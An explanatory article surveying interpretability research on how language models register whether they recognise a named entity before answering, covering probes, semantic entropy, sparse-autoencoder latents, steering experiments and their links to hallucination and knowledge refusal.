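# Entity familiarity and the uncertainty signals language models carry before they answer

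## What does it mean to read a model's uncertainty before it answers?

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, sometimes answer factual questions with fluent statements that are false or made up, which researchers call hallucinations. Warning signs often exist inside the model before it produces the first word of its answer. As the model processes a question, it computes long lists of numbers. A simple statistical classifier can use these numbers to predict, better than chance, whether the model's answer will stay the same over repeated tries, whether the model will decline to answer, and whether the answer will be wrong.

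It is much less clear what these predictions are based on. The numbers may vary with how well the model recognises the entity in the question, meaning the named person, place, work or other thing the question is about. They may vary with the kind of question, since some kinds are easier than others. Or they may represent something closer to confidence in the ordinary sense, a degree of belief in one particular answer. On most questions these coincide, so a classifier can succeed without anyone knowing which one it relies on.

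### Tokens, layers and hidden states

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Tokens are typically three or four characters long, and very common sequences get a token of their own (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024, *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*). Names often break into several tokens. For example, GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, splits "Napoleon" into "N", "ap" and "oleon" (Gottesman and Geva, 2024, *Estimating Knowledge in Large Language Models Without Generating a Single Token*). Given the tokens so far, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The surrounding software picks one according to those probabilities and appends it to the text, and the cycle repeats. The signals discussed here arise while the model processes the question, in the pass that produces the probabilities for the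 first token of the answer.

That pass begins by turning each token into a vector, a fixed-length list of numbers. The vectors then go through a stack of layers, 28 of them in the open model GPT-J and 48 in the largest GPT-2. Each layer adds two updates to the vector at each position. If h(i, ℓ) is the vector for token i after layer ℓ, then

h(i, ℓ) = h(i, ℓ−1) + a(i, ℓ) + m(i, ℓ)

where a is the output of the attention sublayer, which brings in information from other positions, and m is the output of a small feed-forward network that works on one position at a time. The vector h(i, ℓ) is the hidden state at that token and layer. In Meta's Llama 3 8B a hidden state has 4,096 numbers and there are 32 layers, so a question of fifteen tokens leaves behind 480 hidden states, and a researcher has to choose which of them to examine. The researcher also needs access to the model's internals, which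 is why most of the experiments use small open models such as Llama 2 and Gemma 2, old ones by the standards of late 2026.

Each token in these models can attend only to itself and the tokens before it. In the question "When was the player LeBron James born?", the hidden states at "James" therefore depend on everything up to and including the name, but not on "born".

The last token of a name is therefore the first position at which the whole name is available. Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023) studied what happens there in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*. For each of two models, GPT-2 and GPT-J, they used about 1,200 prompts that the model already completed correctly, such as "Beats Music is owned by". They then blocked attention from the final position to chosen earlier positions over a band of layers. Blocking the entity's tokens in the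 middle and upper layers cut the probability of the correct completion by up to 60%. Blocking the rest of the prompt at earlier layers cut it by 35% to 45%. The researchers also converted hidden states into the vocabulary words they most resemble. At the last token of "Joe Montana", GPT-J's top words included "football", "NFL" and "quarterback". In the upper layers, close to half of the fifty top-ranked tokens at an entity's last token appeared in Wikipedia paragraphs about that entity.

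Geva and colleagues infer from this that models recall a fact in three steps. First, early layers gather facts about the entity at its last token, whether or not the question calls for them. Next, information from the rest of the prompt, which specifies the fact wanted, passes to the final position. Attention in the upper layers then extracts that fact from the entity's last token and carries it to the final position, where the answer begins. Geva and colleagues saw such extraction in roughly 70% of predictions. They kept only prompts that the models answered correctly, so their account describes successful recall and doesn't cover what happens when a model has nothing to recall.

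Researchers therefore look for pre-answer signals in two places, one of which is the last token of the entity's name. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) searched there for directions that separate entities a model can recall facts about from entities it cannot. They used a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites a hidden state as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. Gottesman and Geva gave the model no question, only the words "This document describes" followed by a name, and tried to estimate from the name's last token how many questions about that entity the model would get right.

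The other place is the pre-answer position, the last token of the prompt. *Semantic Entropy Probes* (Kossen, Han and colleagues, 2024) compared hidden states there with hidden states from the end of the finished answer. *Does the Truthfulness Signal Survive Code-Mixing?* (2026), a study of questions in mixed Hindi and English, made the same comparison because earlier work disagreed about which position is more informative. In a chat model, the prompt usually ends with fixed formatting tokens that follow every instruction. Ferrando and colleagues used such tokens in a second experiment because they hypothesized that the model gathers information about the whole question there.

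The position where a signal is read limits what it can be about. When the name comes before the requested fact, as in the LeBron James question, a signal at the entity's last token cannot be confidence in a particular date of birth, because nothing up to that point indicates that the question is about a birth. At the pre-answer position, the whole question is available, along with whatever attention has carried over from the name. A signal there could be about the particular answer, but it could equally be entity familiarity carried forward from the name.

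### Linear probes and what they can show

A probe is a small classifier trained to predict a property from a model's hidden states. Alain and Bengio (2016) introduced the term in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* for linear classifiers fitted separately at each layer. They stressed that probes only measure the hidden states and do not affect the network's training.

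To build a probe for wrong answers, a researcher runs the model on some thousands of questions, stores the hidden state h at one position and layer for each, and labels each question 1 if the model's answer was wrong and 0 if it was right. Training then finds a list of weights w, as long as h, and a constant b, so that

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b))

comes out near 1 for the wrong answers and near 0 for the right ones. Geometrically w is a direction, and the score p grows as the hidden state lies further along it. The researcher judges the probe on questions kept out of the training. The procedure is the same for any label. With refusals as the label, the result is a refusal probe.

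The usual yardstick is AUROC, short for the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the chance that a score ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, so that 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Suppose a probe gives two wrong answers the scores 0.9 and 0.4, and two right answers the scores 0.6 and 0.1. Of the four possible pairs of one wrong and one right answer, the wrong one has the higher score in three, and the AUROC is 0.75. The measure does not depend on how common wrong answers are, which makes it convenient for comparing data sets. It also depends on order alone. A probe that scored every wrong answer 0.51 and every right answer 0.50 would have a perfect AUROC, so a high value is no evidence that the scores behave like probabilities. (Some papers multiply by 100: Ferrando and colleagues write 73.2 for what others would write as 0.732.)

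A high AUROC shows that the hidden state carries information that predicts the label, but not that the model uses that information. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, explains that the probe is fitted after the model has been trained and never affects its output, so a good score indicates only a correlation between hidden state and label. *What do your logits know?* (2026) treats this gap between available and used information as well established. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of interpretability research, add that a layer may contain leftovers from earlier processing that no later layer uses. A failed linear probe doesn't show that the information is absent either, since *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) notes that information can be present in a form that no linear probe can extract.

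The more troublesome problem with pre-answer signals is that a signal can predict a label without being about it. *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (Di Cicco, 2026) gives a clear example. Di Cicco trained a probe on the hidden state at the last prompt token of a small model, Qwen3-4B, to predict whether the program it was about to write would pass its tests. Over 444 programming tasks, the probe reached an AUROC of 0.881. But prompt length also predicts failure, with an AUROC of 0.657, and a hidden state can easily encode length, so the probe might have been relying on that. Di Cicco therefore regressed each of the 2,560 numbers in the hidden state on prompt length, subtracted the fitted part and retrained the probe, which still reached an AUROC of 0.842.

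So length explains only a little of that probe's success, but the result doesn't show what explains the rest. The tasks run from easy to hard, so a hidden state that encoded only the problem's apparent difficulty would also predict failure, even if it held no information about the specific program the model was about to write. Subtraction can remove only the confounds that a researcher has thought of and can measure.

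The control task, a common safeguard, does not help much in distinguishing a probe that detects the label from one that detects a correlate of it. The researcher trains a second probe on the same inputs with random labels, then subtracts its accuracy from the first probe's to get a measure called selectivity. This catches a probe that merely memorises its training data, and Belinkov reports that linear probes tend to pass. A probe that detects a correlate of the label would also pass, because the random labels are unrelated to the correlate too.

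Researchers can test whether a model uses a probe's direction by intervening on it. They subtract the hidden state's component along that direction, or add more of the direction while the model runs (steering), and see whether the output changes. If it does, the model uses the direction. If it does not, Barez and colleagues caution that the same information may exist elsewhere in redundant form. Even a clear effect does not fully show what the direction represents. If adding more of it makes a model refuse, the direction might represent "I do not recognise this person", "questions like this one go badly", or simply "refuse".

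### Semantic entropy

A probe for uncertainty needs a label to train on, and much of this work uses semantic entropy. Semantic entropy measures how much a model's answers disagree when it is asked the same question several times, with some randomness in the choice of tokens.

To measure a model's uncertainty, we should count differences in meaning between its answers rather than differences in wording. "Paris", "It's Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris" are three different strings but the same answer. OATML's *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (2024), a blog post that accompanies the Oxford research group's paper of the same title, distinguishes a model that could phrase the same answer in many ways from one that could give many different answers. Only the second is uncertain in a way that bears on whether to believe it.

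Farquhar and colleagues compute the measure in three steps. They sample answers, ten per question in their main experiments. They group the answers by meaning, putting two in the same group when each implies the other in the context of the question; a second language model judges the implication. Then they take the entropy of the group shares. In the simplest version, which needs no access to the model's probabilities, the share p(c) of a group c is the proportion of sampled answers that fall in it, and

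SE = −Σ p(c) ln p(c)

with the sum running over the groups.

Suppose a model is asked ten times where a minor composer was born, and six answers mean Vienna, three mean Graz and one means Linz. The shares are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. These contribute 0.31, 0.36 and 0.23 to the semantic entropy, for a total of about 0.90 nats (the unit used with natural logarithms). The entropy would be ln 10, or about 2.30, if all ten answers had different meanings, and 0 if they all had the same meaning, even if they were worded differently or were all wrong.

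That last property is deliberate. Farquhar and colleagues set out to detect only what they call confabulations, answers that are wrong and also arbitrary, meaning that a different random seed would have produced a different answer. In their example, a model asked for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib sometimes names the right variant of a protein and sometimes a neighbouring one. Semantic entropy misses misconceptions that the model has learned from its training data and repeats every time. It still predicts errors in general fairly well. Across 30 combinations of model and task, its average AUROC for wrong answers was 0.790, against 0.691 for an entropy over wordings, which suggests that many of these models' errors were arbitrary.

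Semantic entropy depends only on the sizes of the groups, not their content, so six answers of Graz and three of Vienna would also give 0.90. For a question with only two possible answers, it cannot exceed ln 2, about 0.69, however little the model knows. A model that reliably says it does not know has a semantic entropy of 0, because its refusals share a meaning, unless the experimenter sets refusals aside. The grouping can also go wrong. In one case, the procedure separated answers that gave a full date from answers that gave only the year, and counted the model as uncertain even though all the answers were compatible with one another.

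Sampling also takes more computation, roughly ten times as much in total as a single answer, according to OATML. To avoid this extra computation, Kossen and colleagues train a semantic entropy probe to predict from one hidden state whether semantic entropy is high or low.

### Four things a pre-answer signal might track

Ferrando and colleagues use the questions "When was the player LeBron James born?" and "When was the player Wilson Brown born?" James is one of the most famous basketball players alive, while Brown is made up. A probe trained to predict errors from the pre-answer position might give the James question a low score and the Brown question a high one. At least four different signals could produce such scores, or a high AUROC over a whole data set of similar questions.

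The simplest possibility is a signal about the kind of question. Kossen and colleagues found that their probes for Llama 2 7B did remarkably well on the biomedical data set BioASQ, even in early layers. They think this is because BioASQ contains many yes-no questions, whose answers can't vary much. A probe that detected only the yes-no form would have scored well. Subject matter can work in the same way, since the topic predicts the errors of a model that is good at science and bad at history. Seo, Lee and Yeo (2025), in *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts*, call this question-side information, because anyone could get it from the question without knowing anything about the model. The kind of question can account for much of the AUROC over a mixed data set, but it cannot by itself account for a difference between James and Brown, because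 the form and topic are the same for both.

The next candidate is entity familiarity, an internal signal that varies with whether, or how well, the model recognises an entity. It would be high for James and low for Brown. Because it concerns the entity as a whole, it would be just as high for the question of who taught James in first grade, which the model very probably can't answer correctly.

A signal could instead track the expected spread of the model's answers, in effect forecasting semantic entropy. This forecast is specific to one model and one question. It should be low for James's date of birth and, if the model tends to guess, high for his first-grade teacher. For Brown's date of birth, the spread is large if the model makes up a new date each time, but there is none if it always declines, even though Brown is an unfamiliar entity. The chat model that Ferrando and colleagues tested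 did decline this question when they did not intervene on it.

The most demanding candidate is confidence in a particular answer. Philosophers call a degree of belief in a proposition a credence, though they attach further conditions to the word. This kind of confidence must be about a specific proposition, so it can differ between answers to the same question. A model might have high confidence that James was born on 30 December 1984 and low confidence that he was born on 1 January 1990. Familiarity and expected spread each have only one value for the question, whichever date someone proposes.

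The candidates therefore predict different things once the comparisons are narrow enough:

| If the signal tracks | James and Brown, same question | Two questions of one kind about James | Two proposed dates for James's birth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kind of question | no difference | no difference | no difference |
| Entity familiarity | difference | no difference | no difference |
| Expected spread | difference if the model guesses about Brown; perhaps none if it declines | possible difference | no difference |
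| Confidence in one answer | difference | possible difference | difference |

Ordinary test sets rarely make such narrow comparisons. They mix famous entities with obscure ones and easy question forms with hard ones. In these sets, fame, stored facts, stable answers and correct answers tend to occur together, so a probe trained to predict any one of them will predict the others to some degree. The four candidates are also not mutually exclusive, since a linear probe is a weighted sum and can combine familiarity, topic and something more specific in whatever proportions best fit its training data.

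Farquhar and colleagues suggest using an uncertainty score to decide when to decline a question, warn the user or look the answer up. If the score measured only familiarity, the system would accept a false statement about a famous person and run unnecessary searches when its answers about obscure people were already correct. A score that measured the kind of question might work on the data set used to develop it but fail on another. A score that measured the expected spread of the model's answers would miss any error the model makes consistently.

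## How does a model register that it recognises an entity, and what does that change?

Activations along some directions in a model's hidden states depend on whether the model recognises a name, and researchers can change those activations to see how the answer changes. Ferrando and colleagues found the best-known examples with sparse autoencoders, so we begin with how those work.

### Sparse autoencoders and steering

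Unlike a probe, a sparse autoencoder starts without a label. It is a small network that learns from a large number of hidden states, all from one layer of a model as it processes ordinary text. Its task is to rebuild each hidden state by adding up a few directions from a dictionary, and it learns the dictionary as it goes. In the version that Ferrando and colleagues used,

a(x) = JumpReLU(x W_enc + b_enc)

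x̂ = a(x) W_dec + b_dec

where x is the hidden state and x̂ the reconstruction. The encoder turns x into a(x), a much longer list with one number for each entry, or latent, in the dictionary. That number is the latent's activation. The JumpReLU function sets it to zero if it falls below the latent's own threshold and otherwise leaves it unchanged. The decoder then multiplies each activation by the latent's direction, which is a row of W_dec, and adds up the results. Training minimises

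‖x − x̂‖² + λ × (number of active latents)

The first term penalises a poor reconstruction, the second penalises the use of many latents, and λ sets the balance between them. Kazei (2026), in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, used a dictionary of 32,768 latents for Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model from Alibaba. The autoencoder represents each hidden state, which has 2,048 numbers, with only 50 active latents.

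The autoencoder's latents have no preassigned meanings. Researchers interpret them after training, usually by reading the passages that activate each one most strongly, and many latents respond to one recognisable topic. However, the latents describe the model's hidden states only approximately. Kazei's dictionary accounted for about half of the variance in the hidden states under study. Che and Li (2026), in *Does the Model Use the Feature?*, also cite evidence that two autoencoders trained on the same data can learn different latents.

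The same arithmetic provides a way to intervene. Since the hidden state is roughly a sum of activations times directions, raising the activation of latent j by α amounts to adding α times its direction d_j:

x_new = x + α d_j

This is called steering with a latent. The researcher makes the change at chosen tokens while the model runs, and the later layers compute from the altered state. Whether a given α is large depends on the length of the hidden state (the square root of the sum of its squared numbers). If d_j has length 1, an α of 400 makes a small change to a hidden state of length 10,000 but a very large change to one of length 200.

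### Latents for known and unknown entities

Ferrando and colleagues took about 35,000 entities (basketball players, films, cities and songs) from Wikidata, a free database of facts. They had the base versions of Gemma 2 2B and 9B, open models from Google, complete sentences about each entity's attributes, such as a player's birthplace and teams or a song's artist and album. (A base model has learned only to continue text and has not yet been trained to be a chat assistant.) An entity counted as known if the model got at least two attributes right, and as unknown if it got all of them wrong. They discarded the entities in between.

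The rule can mislabel entities, because a model can guess an attribute of something it has never come across, or miss the few facts in the data set about something it otherwise knows well. Ferrando and colleagues accept this, since they needed a reasonable contrast between two groups, not a perfect label for each entity. The rule also defines "known" by stored facts rather than by fame or how often the name occurred in training, although these probably go together for most entities.

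Next they took the hidden state at the last token of each name and ran it through Gemma Scope, a public collection of sparse autoencoders for every layer of the Gemma 2 models. For each latent they computed how often it was active on known entities and how often on unknown ones. The difference is the latent's separation score:

s_unknown = f_unknown − f_known

Suppose a latent is active on 600 of 1,000 unknown players and on 30 of 1,000 known ones. Its score as a detector of unknown players is the difference between the two rates, 0.60 − 0.03 = 0.57. A latent that was active on every name would score 0. The score doesn't depend on how strongly a latent is active.

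A latent could score well on players because it responds to something about obscure athletes. To avoid selecting such a latent, Ferrando and colleagues ranked latents by their worst score across the four entity types. If latent A scored 0.9 on players, 0.8 on films, 0.7 on songs and 0.1 on cities, while latent B scored 0.5 on all four, A would have the higher average but B would rank higher because A's worst score is 0.1. They also excluded any latent that was active on more than 2% of random tokens from a large text collection. They call the top-ranked remaining latents the known entity latent and the unknown entity latent.

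In Gemma 2 2B, the separation scores rise through the early layers, peak at about layer 9 and then level off. The latents that work across all four entity types are concentrated in the middle layers, while those in the early layers are weaker and more specialised. This fits the account of recall by Geva and colleagues, in which the early layers gather facts about an entity at the last token of its name. The model can hardly register whether it has facts about an entity before those layers have gathered them.

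Small changes to a name switched which latent was active. The known-entity latent was active on "Michael Jordan", "12 Angry Men" and "Yellow Submarine", and the unknown-entity latent on "Michael Joordan", "20 Angry Men" and "Turquoise Submarine". The names in each pair share most of their words and their apparent topic, so neither latent can be responding only to basketball, films or the Beatles. Sentences about companies, apps, landmarks and invented fantasy places suggested that both latents also respond to entities well beyond the four types used to select them.

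As a further check, Ferrando and colleagues collected 283 titles of songs that came out after the models' training data ended. They included Llama 3.1 8B from Meta, for which they had repeated the search with a different set of autoencoders. The figures are the share of these titles on which each latent was active:

| Latent | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 2 9B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unknown-entity | 53% | 55% | 76% |
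| Known-entity | 6% | 22% | 13.4% |

The pattern is in the expected direction for all three models. But the unknown-entity latent stayed inactive on almost half of the new songs in both Gemma models, so its inactivity is weak evidence that a model recognises a name. Some titles may also have appeared in the training data in other contexts. Two years later, Che and Li tested how well the same two Gemma 2 2B latents separate known from unknown entities on 800 held-out names. The AUROC was 0.874 for the known-entity latent and 0.745 for the unknown-entity latent, both well above chance but not close to perfect separation.

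Ferrando and colleagues compared each latent's activation on a broad sample of web text with the probability the model had given to the token, and found negligible correlations in every model they tested. This is evidence against the explanation that the latents respond to surprising text. A latent for improbable tokens would look like a latent for unknown entities, because famous names are easier to predict from their first few letters than obscure ones. The latents were also far too selective to be tracking improbable tokens, since each was active on only about one token in two hundred in Gemma 2 2B.

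### What changes when researchers push on these latents

All of these findings come from base models, which don't particularly tend to decline questions as chat models do, partly because developers train chat models to. Ferrando and colleagues define knowledge refusal as declining to answer for lack of information, rather than because a request is harmful. They hypothesised that the chat version of Gemma 2 had learned to base such refusals on the entity latents already present in the base version.

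They tested this with 100 questions about unknown entities, steering at the last token of the name and at the formatting tokens that close the user's message. In Gemma 2 2B, the unknown-entity latent raised the refusal rate to nearly 100% for every entity type. It also made the model decline a question about a well-known basketball player. The known-entity latent lowered refusals only slightly overall, but it made the model invent an answer about the made-up player Wilson Brown. Effects on Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B were similar but weaker, and in Llama the known-entity latent did not reduce refusals.

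The steering experiments used large values of α, between 400 and 550, or about twice the length of the hidden state in the layers concerned. The comparison runs used ten randomly chosen latents at the same layer and strength. The replies were sensitive to the value of α. Gemma 2 2B does not know the player Leo Barnhorst, but when asked where he was born, the unsteered model answered Berlin. With α at 200 and 300 it replied that it had no access to real-time information, and at 400 that it could find nothing about such a player. At 500 it called him a professional soccer player, at 600 it declined again, and from 700 upwards its replies began with stray fragments of text.

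Ferrando and colleagues also ran the experiment in reverse by removing the unknown-entity direction from the model altogether. Every layer writes its updates into the hidden state through output matrices. If d is the direction, scaled to length 1, then replacing each such matrix W with

W_new = W − W dᵀ d

leaves the model unable to write anything along d, at any layer or token. Refusals about unknown entities fell sharply. This matters because it doesn't depend on an outsized push. It suggests that the chat model needs the direction for at least some of its ordinary refusals.

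Entity recognition also affects how the model retrieves facts. In the upper layers, certain attention heads, the units that copy information from one token to another, do this retrieval. Two such heads in Gemma 2 2B extract "Clippers", "Raptors" and "NBA" from the name of the basketball player Kawhi Leonard. Both attend more to the name of a known entity than to that of an unknown one. Steering with the unknown-entity latent at the name's last token reduced the heads' attention to the name, even when the name was well known, and steering with the known-entity latent increased it.

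Much weaker steering was enough for this experiment, with α at 100 in Gemma and 20 in Llama. The known-entity latent raised average attention significantly more than all ten random latents in both Gemma models, and more than seven of the ten in Llama. The unknown-entity latent lowered it significantly more than nine of the ten random latents in Gemma 2 2B and all ten in Llama, but only one of the ten in Gemma 2 9B, where the second-ranked unknown-entity latent did much better. So in these models, the unfamiliarity of a name seems to make a refusal more likely and, separately, to reduce the retrieval of facts that would otherwise have supplied an answer.

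The latents only modestly affected what the model said about its own knowledge. Ferrando and colleagues asked Gemma 2 2B whether it was sure that it knew an entity, yes or no. The model favoured "yes" even for unknown entities. Steering with the unknown-entity latent reduced this preference for known names, and steering with the known-entity latent slightly increased it for unknown ones.

### A separate latent for uncertainty

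The entity latents are active at the name, often before the question is complete. Ferrando and colleagues therefore ran a second search on one of the formatting tokens at the end of the prompt. They used chat models, dropped every question the model refused to answer, and looked for latents whose activation differed between correct and wrong answers. Because a latent could fire in both cases but more strongly in one, they ranked latents by a t-statistic instead of a firing rate. The t-statistic divides the gap between the two average activations by the chance variation expected in that gap. As before, they picked the latent whose worst score across entity types was best.

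The main result is for Gemma 2B IT, an older chat model than Gemma 2. The analysis excludes players because the model refused nearly all questions about them. On held-out questions, the top-scoring latent predicted wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.732. In ordinary text, this latent is active on statements that something is undisclosed or undecided, such as a fire whose cause "remains under investigation" or a game whose release platforms have not been announced.

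This latent could represent more than the entity latents can, because the whole question precedes the formatting token and the activation can therefore differ between two questions about the same film. It also activates on texts about missing information in general, whether or not they contain an unfamiliar name. However, the AUROC does not show that the latent responds to more than familiarity. The data set defines unknown entities as those about which a model got everything wrong, so they must contribute many of the errors. A latent that only carried "unfamiliar name" forward to the end of the prompt would also separate right answers from wrong ones on such data.

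### A default refusal circuit in Claude

In 2025, researchers at Anthropic traced a more detailed version of the mechanism in the company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku. They used a tool related to the sparse autoencoder, in which entries called features play the same role as latents. For a single prompt, they built a graph showing which features contributed to the next token and which other features had activated or suppressed those.

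One example is Michael Batkin, a name the model doesn't recognise. The model completes the bare text "Michael Batkin plays the sport of" with "pickleball", which is reasonable because a sentence that begins this way nearly always ends with a sport. But if a user in a chat asks which sport Batkin plays, the model apologises and replies that it can find no record of him.

In the chat case, the graph contains "can't answer" features that promote the apology. Features that are active in almost any user-assistant conversation feed into them, which suggests that the "can't answer" features are on by default. Features for unfamiliar names also activate them. These unfamiliar-name features seem to be active whenever a name appears, unless something suppresses them, as happens with Michael Jordan. Features specific to Jordan activate "known entity" and "known answer" features, which suppress the "can't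 answer" features, and the model replies that he plays basketball.

When the researchers then activated the "known answer" features in the question about Batkin, the model named an apparently random sport, in one case chess. Suppressing the same features in the question about Jordan sometimes made it reply with a word such as "Hypothetical". Activating the unfamiliar-name features was not enough to make the model refuse to answer about Jordan, and the interventions had to be strong compared with the features' normal activations. The researchers concluded that they had found only part of the mechanism.

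On this account, a hallucination can arise when the "can't answer" features are suppressed without good reason. When asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, the model named a famous paper on image recognition that he did not write. When asked the same about a less prominent researcher, it replied that it could not name one. Several of the "known entity" and "known answer" features from the Jordan question were also active for Karpathy, though more weakly. Suppressing them made the "can't answer" features more active and eventually produced a refusal. Plausibly, the name was familiar enough to switch off the refusal, but nothing checked whether the model could name one of his papers. If so, this kind of signal helps least with errors about well-known entities.

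### Does the model ordinarily use these latents?

Strong steering can change behaviour through mechanisms the model never uses by itself. Che and Li tested whether this happened with the two latents that Ferrando and colleagues had published for Gemma 2 2B. They first reproduced the steering at α = 400, which raised refusals on 400 questions about unknown entities from 33% to 79%. They counted any reply that expressed ignorance, declined or rejected the premise as a refusal. They then set the unknown-entity latent to chosen values at only the last token of the name. A high but natural value, near the 95th percentile of what the latent reaches on unaltered prompts, raised refusals by 1.5 percentage points, which could be due to chance. The extreme value that the published steering reaches raised them by 12 points.

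Setting a separately fitted refusal direction to a value typical of refused prompts raised refusals of instructions by 29 points, which shows that the test can detect an effect where there is one.

They also swapped latent values within 148 pairs of similar questions, one about a known entity and the other about an unknown one. The model refused the unknown-entity questions 27.7 percentage points more often. Copying the unknown-entity latent's value into the question about the known entity reproduced 12% of that gap, or about 3 points, and copying the known-entity latent's value reproduced 5%. Swaps in the other direction removed 7% and 20% of the gap, respectively. None of these four effects was clearly different from zero.

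The known-entity latent failed another natural test. Che and Li asked the same questions using an entity's common name and a rare alias, such as *Battlefield Play4Free* and "BFP4F". Accuracy was 11.2 points higher with the common name. Copying the whole hidden state from the common name to the alias recovered 10.6 of those points, but copying only the latent's value recovered none.

Familiarity still seems to influence refusal, but the information about it seems to be spread over much more of the hidden state than one latent. Che and Li also tested a simpler direction, the difference between the average hidden state for known entities and the average for unknown ones. In Llama 3.1 8B, copying a name's position along this direction reproduced 89% of the gap in refusals, but removing the direction erased only 7%. In Gemma 2 2B, copying reproduced 27% and removal erased 61%. Later layers may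 compensate for an edit at a single point, which would make the direction look less important than it is.

It is less clear how this fits with the removal experiment by Ferrando and colleagues, in which deleting the unknown-entity direction from the weights sharply reduced refusals. The results may differ because the weight edit blocks the direction at every layer and token, whereas Che and Li altered one token at one layer. When Che and Li edited their refusal direction at one token and layer, refusals fell by 5 or 6 points, compared with 45 points when they deleted it everywhere.

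*Perfect Detection, Failed Control* (2026) describes a sharper split between detecting an invented name and declining to answer. One direction separated real from fake entities extremely well, with a gap nearly seven times the average for random directions, but it also made the opening words of a refusal less likely. When the model was asked for the capital of Norlandia, a made-up country, the hidden state at layer 25 predicted "Nor", the start of the country's name, with about 99% probability. Removing the detecting direction left that prediction essentially unchanged. A probe on such a model could therefore detect an unfamiliar name with near certainty while the model still made up an answer.

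Che and Li mention another replication, by Caio Vicentino, on a Qwen model. Steering a single entity feature did not bring the model's confidence closer to its accuracy, and removing several features together increased hallucination. *Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models* (2026), which treats familiarity as a matter of degree, also includes refusal steering.

### Is refusal really the default?

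In the account of Claude 3.5 Haiku, the model refuses by default, and recognising an entity suppresses the refusal. Newer work suggests that this varies between models. Kazei put 784 factual questions to Qwen3-1.7B, which answered 235 correctly, got 402 wrong and refused 147. It refused only questions about events after its training cutoff, and nearly all of those questions name a year. On 153 obscure questions about earlier events, it got about two thirds wrong and never refused.

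Kazei found latents in Qwen3-1.7B that mark an upcoming refusal. The most important one promotes the word "As", which begins most of the model's refusals ("As of my knowledge cutoff"). Kazei also searched for a comparable latent that marks made-up answers, but found only latents for topics and phrasing. Kazei concludes that the model attempts an answer by default and that refusal is the exception, apparently triggered by a recent date. The search covered one dictionary at one layer, so a marker may exist elsewhere. It also provides little evidence about names in particular, because an obscure question can concern a familiar thing. For example, one of Kazei's questions asks who won Best Actor at the 1968 Academy Awards.

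Llama 3.2 3B behaved differently on the same questions, refusing 97.5% of those about recent events that it failed to answer correctly. Kazei therefore groups it with Gemma and Claude. The difference probably comes from post-training. Meta trained Llama 3 to refuse questions that it had answered confidently but incorrectly, and Kazei finds no equivalent in the description of Qwen3.

Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, examined ten newer chat models from five families, including Qwen 3.5, Gemma 3 and Phi-4. At the pre-answer position, they calculated a margin by subtracting the score of the most likely first token of an "I don't know" from the score of the most likely first token of an answer. A positive margin predicts that the model will answer, and the margin's sign matched the model's behaviour in 97.6% of cases. Because each layer adds its updates to the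 hidden state, they could split the margin into contributions from individual attention heads and feed-forward networks.

In all ten models a small share of these components, typically about 5%, had a clear causal effect on the margin. Those that favour answering tend to be in earlier layers, while those that favour abstaining tend to come later and often fail to outweigh them. On average, 27% of unanswerable questions still had a positive margin. Amplifying the components that favour answering nearly eliminated unnecessary refusals, but amplifying those that favour abstaining, even by a factor of 1,000, did little to stop unfounded answers.

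That looks more like Kazei's picture of Qwen than the account of Claude, since the tendency to answer appears first and the signal against answering appears late. However, the questions did not test whether the model recognises a name. Some had no definite answer, and others came with a passage that lacked the necessary information. A model could well refuse by default on one kind of question and answer by default on another.

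*The Model Knows Your Project, Not You* (2026) reports a similar division between models for names. Some models in its panel often refused when they did not recognise a person, while others always produced a confident-looking biography.

### The same unknown name, a different question

Even a single model can decline some questions about unfamiliar names and invent answers to others. For *Relational Linearity is a Predictor of Hallucinations*, Lu, Liu and colleagues (2026) created 3,000 questions about invented entities, 200 for each of 15 relations. A relation is the kind of fact asked for, such as a company's chief executive or the instrument a person plays. The questions include who runs Dalete Systems, which constellation the star Bolo-03459 belongs to and what country Tedoso Hall is in. A search of Wikipedia and Wikidata found possible real matches for only 5 of the 3,000. Because the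 right response is always to decline, Lu and colleagues counted any specific answer as a hallucination.

One hypothesis is that some relations make it easy for a model to invent an answer. In many models, one fixed operation roughly turns the hidden state of any landmark into the hidden state of its country. The same operation would then also produce a country for a landmark that does not exist. No fixed operation works well for a person's father, where the answer depends on having learned about that particular person.

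To measure this, Lu and colleagues used real entities. For each relation they fitted a matrix W and a vector b that predict the hidden state o of the answer from the hidden state s of the entity:

ô = W s + b

They then used held-out examples to measure how much closer ô was to the true o than s was, using the cosine of the angle between the vectors, which is 1 if they point the same way. The average improvement is the relation's linearity. It was 0.94 for the relation from a landmark to its country and 0.62 for the relation from a company to its chief executive.

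Across the 15 relations, linearity correlated with hallucination rate in all four main models, which were chat versions of Gemma, Llama, Mistral and Qwen with 7 or 8 billion parameters. The correlations ranged from 0.58 in Llama to 0.84 in Mistral, so linearity accounts for about a third of the variation in hallucination rate between relations in Llama and about 70% in Mistral. In two larger Mistral models, the correlations were 0.90 at 24 billion parameters and 0.58 at 123 billion.

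Recognition is therefore only one factor in whether the model declines to answer, since the kind of fact requested strongly predicted refusal even though all the names were invented. A probe that predicts refusal over a mixed set of questions could owe some of its success to the kind of fact requested rather than the name.

The evidence for the proposed mechanism is weaker than the evidence for the pattern. Lu and colleagues stress that they found a correlation and did not intervene on the models. Relations that are easy to fit with a matrix also tend to have few possible answers, and a model is more likely to guess a continent correctly than the name of someone's father. Linearity still helped predict hallucination under five of the six controls they tried for the range of answers, but the effect was no longer significant when they controlled only for the effective number of answers.

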